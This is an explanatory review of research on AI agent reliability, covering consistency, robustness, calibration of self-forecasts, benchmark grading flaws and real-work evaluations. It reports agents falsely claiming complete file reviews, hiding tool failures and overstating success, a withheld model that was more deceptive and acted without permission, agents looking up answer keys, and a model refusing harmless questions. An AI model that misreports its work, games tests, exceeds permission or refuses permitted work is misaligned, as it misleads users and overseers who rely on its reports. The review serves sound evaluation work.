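
Robustness is the ratio of an agent's accuracy under changed conditions to its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.9, as does one that falls from 20% to 18%.

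To measure safety, GPT-4o checked the record of each run for broken rules, such as charging the wrong amount or opening an account without checking the customer's identity. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. If 4% of tasks have a violation and the average severity is 0.5, the score is 0.98.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability depends on how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The researchers left safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still score well.

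### Small gains over two years

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's limited set of tools makes consistent behavior easier, while GAIA's open web gives agents more ways to fail. GPT-5.5 has a reliability score of 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

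Outcome consistency was low for all the models. It ranges from 0.58 to 0.84 in the GAIA results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page. An agent would score 0.84 if all five runs had the same outcome on three quarters of the tasks and one run differed on the rest, so even the most consistent agents probably gave mixed results on a substantial share of tasks. The agents tended to take similar types of action in each run, but in a different order.

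Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The researchers think this may be because a larger model can approach a task in more ways, so its runs differ more. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their advantage was smaller in reliability than in accuracy.

Agents coped well with faults and changed formats but were sensitive to rewording. Conventional software is usually less tolerant of format changes and breaks when a field is renamed. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when tools failed, but 11 lost more than a tenth of it when requests were reworded. Rewording did less damage on τ-bench, probably because a misread request there still leads to one of a few possible actions, while on GAIA it can lead to an entirely different web search.

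The result on faults is less impressive than it looks. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the testing software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and then 70%. About a tenth of faults would remain after those retries, so only around 2% of all calls would fail. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested a small selection of the disruptions that deployed agents face.

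Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and severe violations were rare. But each agent had only 130 normal runs on these tasks, and an agent that did something disastrous in one run out of 100 would have about a 27% chance of completing all 130 without a disaster. The study therefore supports the claim that violations have become less common, but it provides little evidence about the rarest and most severe ones.

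The models in the study are no longer the best available. In late November 2026, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's live dashboard, still covered the same 15 models and none from the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families. The newest models it covered, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, fit the earlier pattern, since they were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

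### How far to trust the scores

Rabanser and colleagues call their findings "tentative". Their two benchmarks cover little of what people ask agents to do, and five runs per task can miss occasional failures. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would succeed in all five runs 59% of the time and look perfectly consistent.

The researchers used only one scaffold for each benchmark. A public review of their preprint on PREreview pointed out that practitioners improve reliability mainly through the scaffold, by adding retries, fallbacks and human checks. The study therefore tested models in a fairly plain setup, and a finished product such as a Dot could do better or worse. The researchers plan to test more advanced scaffolds, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

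They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't let users change it, so those ran on their default settings. Some variation remains even at zero, because calculations on a busy server can come out slightly differently. A developer might use a higher temperature to get better results, so the study may overestimate consistency in real use.

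Faulty answer keys distort reliability scores. In τ-bench, 24 of the original 50 airline tasks had errors. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the corrected test, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights that the policy did not allow it to cancel. An agent that follows the policy fails such a task every time. Removing these tasks raised accuracy considerably and improved almost every agent's predictability and safety scores, since agents no longer looked overconfident when they were right. Consistency did not reliably improve, probably in part because an agent that fails an impossible task five times out of five gets full marks for consistency.

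GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could look up the answers. The scaffold gave them access to a folder containing the answer key, and some agents visited websites that had copied it. An agent that looks up the answers scores high on both accuracy and consistency. The researchers closed these loopholes before publishing the final version. They also added a missing component, without which agents had failed every task involving an Excel file.

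The preprint's consistency formula also had a mistake, which four readers reported. It compared two estimates of how much the results varied, one of which was always larger unless all the runs agreed. Any task with mixed results therefore scored zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times. The corrected formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04 respectively. But it describes only the observed runs, and small samples make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 over five runs, because the runs sometimes agree by chance.

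Combining the measures into one score also takes judgment. The PREreview reviewer objected that equal weights don't suit every use, since a bank cares far more about compliance than about variable costs. If some of the measures tend to rise and fall together, the score counts the same quality twice.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on models from late 2026. Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The models answered without tools, so the exam tests models rather than agents, but an agent that operates a computer from screenshots needs the same basic skills.

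The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that have different names, a different order or a different picture. Every model answered every question six times. The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four questions right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. It is the product of the four questions' individual pass^4 scores. A model that gives 23 correct answers out of 24 scores only 33% for that family.

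The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their family pass^4 averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large ones on family pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Part of that gap arose because Claude Opus 5.5 refused some harmless questions, which the researchers counted as failures.

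Kelly and colleagues conclude that the top models rarely fail for lack of capability, because they solved nearly every family at least once in 16 tries. That standard is very easy to meet, since one correct answer to any of a family's four questions is enough. The results for individual questions suggest a different explanation for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times. It was therefore almost perfectly consistent, and most of its lost points came from a few questions it always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly and half from questions it answered correctly only some of the time.

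A model that failed one question in a family usually got the others right. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one problem question. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In a family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant and mostly solved the other three. This pattern makes it hard for users to learn what even a consistent model can't do. A bookkeeper may find that an agent always handles a certain kind of invoice but fails every time the layout is slightly different.

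Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging positions or directions and miscounting objects. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, assigned these causes, and a Google model that repeated the work agreed on 84% of cases.

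More reasoning helped much more with text than with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55% to 98% on math and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. A customer who pays for more reasoning may therefore still get an agent that misreads charts.

These failure rates are higher than a user would see on ordinary questions because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. However, they finished writing the questions before 16 of the 18 models came out. A person working without a calculator or other aids got 91% of the original questions right, which is below the single-try scores of the best models. The researchers didn't test whether people would answer correctly all 16 times.

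### Is reliability separate from capability?

An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one could argue that developers only need to make agents more capable and reliability will follow. This is partly right, because a high success rate guarantees a high level of consistency, at least on the tasks in the test. If an agent's average success rate, a, is at least one half, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)^2, which is zero at a 50% success rate, 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%.

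Humanity's First Exam supports the same conclusion. Its 18 models rank in almost the same order by accuracy on a single try as by family pass^4, with only two neighboring pairs swapped. Someone choosing among those models would have learned little from the extra runs about which was most reliable, but would have learned how often that model fails.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only near perfect accuracy. They say agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as agents improve. At 80% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so accuracy only loosely constrains it. On telecom support tasks, agents may now be close to the point where accuracy determines consistency, but on the airline tasks they are not. Users also tend to give better agents harder work, which could keep agents in the range where consistency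 can vary widely at the same accuracy.

The Princeton results do show that accuracy and consistency can diverge, but partly because of how the researchers define consistency. The least accurate agent on GAIA got 12.9% of tasks right and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, as high as any other agent's. It was consistent mostly because it failed the same tasks every time. That has some value, since a user can learn to avoid those tasks, but few people would call the agent reliable.

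Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a given period under given conditions, so an agent that always fails has zero reliability. Pass^k is closer to this definition than the Princeton formula is. Rabanser and colleagues respond that the traditional definition requires agreement on what counts as a failure, what tasks the system will face and under what conditions. No such agreement exists yet for agents that can encounter any website or instruction, so the researchers offer their measures as a practical starting point.

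Accuracy and reliability are scored on scales that aren't comparable, which also weakens the claim that reliability "lags" behind accuracy. Across the 15 agents on the Princeton dashboard, average accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Most agents already score close to 1 for handling faults and changed formats, and even the worst agent gets credit for failing consistently. The overall score therefore can't rise much, however quickly agents improve. The low consistency among agents that succeed on most GAIA tasks is better evidence of a real problem than the slow rise of the overall score.

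The case for measuring reliability separately from accuracy is strongest for robustness and safety. High accuracy on neatly worded tasks doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy on messy ones, nor does it limit how severe the failures can be. If an agent were 99% accurate, a company would still want to know whether it misplaced files or deleted them when it failed.

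## Whether an agent can tell when it has failed or will fail

An agent's failures do less harm if the agent flags them. The bookkeeper with the erratic agent, for example, would not have to check all 100 invoices if the agent stated low confidence on the ones it got wrong.

### Scoring stated confidence

Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on each of ten tasks and succeeds on six. Its calibration error is the gap between its confidence and its success rate, 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. If its confidence varies across tasks, researchers group tasks with similar confidence, measure the gap in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

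The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. This agent's ratings always tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between confidence and result, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better. Here the score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33. An agent's expected score is best when it states its true chance of success, so exaggerating doesn't help.

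If the agent had said 60% every time, it would have had perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.24, but its user still couldn't have told which four tasks failed. The table adds a third agent, which states 95% on the six tasks that succeed and 85% on the four that fail.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten tasks | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
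| 60% on all ten tasks | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 95% on successes, 85% on failures | 0.37 | 1 | 0.29 |

The third agent has the worst calibration but is the most useful, because once its user notices that jobs rated 85% tend to fail, the user can check only those. A user can correct bad calibration with a record of past results, but even with that record, a rating that is the same for every job can't help the user tell which ones are likely to fail.

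The Brier score also improves when an agent gets better at its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence scores 0.09, even though it can't tell which tasks it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability as 1 minus the Brier score, so any gain may come partly from higher accuracy.

### Forecasts, ratings and accounts

Before starting a job, an agent can predict whether it will succeed, which helps a user decide whether to delegate the job. After finishing, it can rate its confidence in the result, which helps the user decide what to check. It can also report what it did, such as reading every file or running the tests.

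Researchers need many forecasts and ratings to judge their accuracy, because each one is a probability. An agent's account of what it did is either true or false, so anyone with a record of the run can check it. An agent can truthfully report that all the tests passed but wrongly conclude that the program works. It can also give sound advice about a contract while falsely claiming to have read the appendix.

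### Rewards for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes overconfident errors partly to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right can therefore expect 0.2 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance. Developers who train and choose models for high scores end up with models that guess. Only one of the influential tests the paper reviews gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

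The same incentive to guess applies to agents. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists SWE-bench, which tests agents on real software repairs, among the tests with all-or-nothing grading. Penalizing wrong answers would change the incentive. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it had more than a 75% chance of being right.

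But rewarding guesses is not quite the same as rewarding overconfidence. A model could answer every question and still say, when asked, that it was only 20% sure, since an ordinary test doesn't grade that statement. Explaining overconfidence requires a further assumption, such as that graders prefer answers that sound confident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes this effect as models learning to maximize perceived confidence and fluency because these correlate with reward.

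Better grading also would not remove every error. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a language model that predicts text well will produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. Some recent models are much better calibrated than others, although the developers of both report results on the same all-or-nothing tests. These tests probably do encourage overconfidence, but developers seem able to counteract that incentive.

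### Forecasts before starting

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Claude models were an exception, improving in both calibration and discrimination as they became more capable.

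In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, paying $1 for a solved task and charging $1 for a failed one. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Models could see how their earlier contracts had turned out. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of success, so it was mainly the inflated estimates that cost them money. Every model remained overconfident, even after failing repeatedly.

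Barkan and colleagues had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning in these two experiments, because a model might otherwise have solved the task before forecasting. But 2026 models still overestimate their success on longer tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026), which tests models on work in a computer terminal, found that forecasts exceeded actual success rates by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because success rates fell more than forecasts did.

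That last result suggests that the choice of tests may partly explain the models' overconfidence. Researchers prefer tests that current models often fail, and a model that doesn't account for this unusual difficulty will predict too many successes. Its forecasts might be more accurate on ordinary work. This could explain poor calibration, but it would not explain a failure to rank the tasks within a test by likelihood of success.

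### Doubt during a run

A warning partway through a task could save money and prevent damage. But a long task usually has many valid routes, so it is hard to judge whether an agent is "right" at a given step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines confidence at each step as the chance that the whole run will succeed, given everything that has happened so far.

Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for this estimate after every tool call on 499 software repairs. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the first step. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than those that didn't.

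In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), confidence instead fell during runs, but it was no more informative. A separate agent built on the same model reviewed runs in progress on 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, and estimated the chance of success. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the run to 17% at three quarters, while the true success rate was 27%. Estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed.

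*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation from online research tasks. Low confidence in the middle of a run often reflects an approach that the agent is about to abandon. In one task, the agent had to identify a school headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as its first few searches led nowhere. It then tried a better combination of clues, found Francis L. Bartels, and finished at 95% confidence. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change of direction.

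Across five open models and three sets of questions, none of the signals that Li and colleagues tested had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run. Combining several signals didn't help. Stopping an agent as soon as it expresses doubt would therefore interrupt many runs that were going to succeed.

### Ratings after finishing

Kaddour and colleagues also had agents judge finished repairs. The judging agent saw the task and the proposed code change, and could explore the project but not run it.

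| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after finishing | AUROC before starting | AUROC after finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work did not help the agents spot failures and may have made them worse at it. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance, but they go the same way for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from what made the task difficult. In one case, an agent that had read only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk. After seeing a tidy but wrong solution, the reviewing agent estimated 82%.

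These reviewers were fresh agents with no memory of doing the work, so the experiment tests whether a model can judge work like its own. An agent might do better if it reported doubts it had while working, or if it could run the code.

When the researchers told reviewers to look for bugs instead of asking whether the solution was correct, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about twice the cost. GPT-5.2-Codex improved only because its estimates all fell by a similar amount. Adjusting its original estimates using past results would have cut the error to 0.01. Claude Opus 4.5 also seemed to get better at picking out failures, with its AUROC rising from 0.55 to 0.64, but that gain was not statistically significant.

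Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its own work after finishing a task and found more progress. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination also generally improved on τ-bench's customer service tasks, but not on GAIA's research questions, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Agents have thus become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not consistently better at identifying which tasks they got right. The τ-bench result rests on only 26 tasks, which are narrow enough that an agent may more easily notice when a case is unusual.

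Li and colleagues found much better discrimination between successful and failed runs once a run was over. The confidence agents stated at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85, far above the figures for software repairs. The type of task may explain this. An agent that has found Bartels can check each clue against a biography, but after repairing a program it may never see the hidden tests used to grade the repair. Some of the 0.85 may also come from recognizing that certain questions are hard. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* warns that scores pooled across tasks mix this recognition with real foresight about a particular run.

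The newest models err in different directions when they predict their own scores. *AgentTime* (2026) had agents do this on ProgramBench, a set of programming tasks with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 points and predicted high scores even for failed work. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes predicted scores in the mid-90s for runs that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than ten points. Underestimating is safer, but Claude Opus 5 could also overestimate its score by a wide margin. On one task, it and GPT-5.6 Sol both recognized that the work had gone badly, but each predicted about 70%, and the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

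### False accounts of finished work

An agent should find it easier to report its own actions accurately than to estimate a probability, because the record of those actions is usually still in the model's input. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested this kind of reporting by asking agents to review sets of files, such as the code for a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to say how much they had covered. All the files fit within each model's input limit, so an agent could have read everything. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line found only in that file.

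In 1,140 runs by 12 models, agents left at least one file unopened 68% of the time. Skipping a file can be sensible, but the user needs to know about it. The agent falsely claimed to have covered everything in 53% of the incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in another 27%, and disclosed it in only 20%. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and more capable models were no more honest about gaps.

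The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their users at least knew about the gap.

Dividing the work among several agents made coverage more complete. But when a review still had gaps, every model tested this way failed to disclose them in the final report at least 83% of the time. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from its helper agents without verifying them.

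These rates come from five scenarios that the researchers made demanding, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims. They don't show how often an agent misreports an average job. Agents do misreport real work, though. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified about 340 inaccurate claims and found that 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong copy of the project, leaving the user's request unfinished.

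Most of this can be explained without assuming deliberate lying. An agent may treat a successful intermediate step as proof of the final result. Training could encourage that if a grader sees only a convincing summary and can't tell whether the agent did the work. Smyth and colleagues think this is a plausible cause but did not test it. Agents also misreport when a task is impossible. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that agents facing obstacles such as broken tools sometimes hid the failure and claimed to have done things they hadn't.

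Agents' admissions of failure are much more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with records of what they had done. Nine reports made unsupported claims, and all nine described the work as complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record.

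### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Deception was one of two problems that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra the day before it released Dots. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier OpenAI models at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more deceptive than its predecessor about its own actions and more inclined to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

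The model had become both more capable and less trustworthy. NPR called OpenAI's decision a delay, while Zeff wrote that the company was scrapping the release and would focus on making future models safer.

Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, reported its work more accurately than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reports that, at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work at the end of coding tasks four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, for example by claiming to have completed or verified something it hadn't. In another test, the search tool a task called for was unavailable, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often.

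OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it in its products, so the results are not estimates of everyday rates. Someone using a Dot, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, can also learn little from a ratio alone, because a fourfold reduction could be from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Fortune (2026) that the system card didn't give the number of questions in a different test, which measured factual errors.

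### Training models to admit failures

After finding that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained a later model, GPT-5 Thinking, on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after this work, yet 94% of those models' incomplete file reviews were misleading. The training may have reduced false claims about impossible tasks without much affecting false claims about feasible but tedious tasks.

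In December 2025, OpenAI published a different method in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, the researchers asked it to report whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. They rewarded this "confession" only for honesty, and it did not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that had cheated on a programming test therefore gained nothing by hiding the cheating in its confession.

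In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If a model misbehaved in 10% of cases, a 4.4% rate would mean that it failed to confess almost half the times it misbehaved.

Confessions also don't prevent the misbehavior, and the researchers found that training made the confessions only modestly more honest. A more basic limit is that a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed, and the results on software repairs suggest that such mistakes are common.

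### When to check the work independently

A confidence rating can help a user decide what to check if the agent's ratings have been reliable on similar work. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 jobs and its user has time to check half. Checking 50 jobs at random would find about 20 failures. If the agent's ratings have an AUROC of 0.85 and follow bell curves of equal width for successes and failures, checking the 50 lowest-rated jobs would find about 33. At an AUROC of 0.55, roughly what Claude Opus 4.5 achieved on finished repairs, it would find about 22, so the ratings would barely help.

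Even the better ratings would leave about seven failures among the 50 unchecked jobs. That might be acceptable for background research that someone will read critically anyway, but not for payments and other irreversible actions, which need a check before the agent takes them. For research tasks, Li and colleagues found that rerunning those with low final confidence worked better than interrupting them midway.

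Users should generally believe an agent that reports a problem, but should not treat the absence of a report as evidence that the work is sound. The best way to check an agent's claim that it took an action is to look at a record the agent did not write, such as the sent-mail folder, file history or test output. These records prove only that the action took place. In the case of the misdirected code, the log would have correctly shown 225 passed tests, and only someone who looked at the destination would have found the mistake.

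Asking another AI model is a weaker outside check than it appears. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict whether each repair would succeed before any work began. The models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the researchers had the models look for bugs in the finished repairs, the models agreed less often, and 38% of their shared predictions were correct.

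## Test scores compared with real work

Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on APEX-Agents, a set of multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Agents do far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects such as floor plans, advertisements and web apps. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent did 15.8% of the projects as well as a paid professional had.

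That agent ran on Claude Fable 5, whose successor Fable 5.1 scores 68.6% on APEX-Agents, so a difference in models can't explain much of the gap. The gap probably comes from which jobs each test includes and what counts as success.

### Choosing and grading the tasks

A benchmark score is an average over tasks that the benchmark's creators picked, and a user's work may be a different mix. Suppose an agent completes 95% of clearly specified tasks and 40% of vague ones. It would score about 90% on a test where nine in ten tasks are clearly specified, but it would complete only about 68% of the tasks in an office where half are clearly specified.

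The choice of tasks can also lower scores. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a benchmark on which the best model scores 12%. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance, so an insurer can't tell from the score how an agent would handle routine claims.

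Many tests favor agents because test creators need tasks that software can grade. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, much as schools coach students for an exam. Hong and colleagues work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

Grading real work automatically is difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens an agent's files in the appropriate software and decides whether a client would accept them. The center adjusted the AI judge until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human judges' rate of 3.3%. But the AI judge accepted more than twice as many projects from two newer models as people did.

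| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

GPT-5.5's bathroom design shows what such a judge can miss. The agent delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice this. The AI judge still ranked the AI models almost correctly, so it could help researchers track progress, but a client couldn't rely on it to decide whether a project is finished.

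### Code a maintainer would accept

Software has better automatic grading than most fields because a program can run a project's tests, but passing those tests is a lower standard than working programmers apply. METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had screened for faulty tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

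The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. They also rejected about a third of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had accepted, so METR counted 68% acceptance as a full score. With that adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their automatic score, compared with 35 points without it.

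Some of the rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually get comments and revise. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of these problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has since built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. For each task, the maintainer lists "blockers", faults serious enough to stop a change from being accepted. A solution with any blocker scores zero, and the score for any other solution depends on how many other quality criteria it meets.

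One task was to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The program's output was the same, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. But if a programmer later changed where warnings go, the first line would end up in one place and the rest in another. The maintainer had classed this as a problem that must be fixed before the code could be accepted.

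Opus 4.8 was the best model on the original FrontierCode in June 2026, scoring 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported in November that Fable 5.2 led Anthropic's comparison with 49.1%. The two versions are different tests, so the June and November scores don't show how much models improved. Under the original rules, a change can clear every blocker and still lose points for style, so the share of changes a maintainer would accept can be higher than the score but not lower.

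An AI model grades some of the criteria, so unreliable judging is again a problem, although Cognition's researchers reviewed every task. Epoch AI reviewed an intermediate version of the benchmark in *FrontierCode 1.1* and gave the verdict "Not enough info". Cognition keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train models on them, but this makes the benchmark harder for outsiders to check.

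### Standards that nobody wrote down

In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong and colleagues point out that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

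In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It capped their output length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. Its instructions could hardly have listed everything Epoch's designers would leave out. A new employee might not know what to leave out either, but would learn after a few corrections.

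Epoch AI had seen similar problems in February, when its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate parts of his job. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable at first glance, but Epoch reported that the article had so many flaws in style and accuracy that Ho would rather have started again.

Epoch published a further round on November 17. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six models by hand and found that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would limit how much they could improve by reviewing their own work.

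These results come from a few tasks at one research group, and another employer might be less demanding. Epoch's average may also understate progress. Before the October round, Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay low while agents take over more of the work.

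### Agents in daily use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers real work that the company's researchers gave to agents. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports the 25% success rate as a 75% failure rate.

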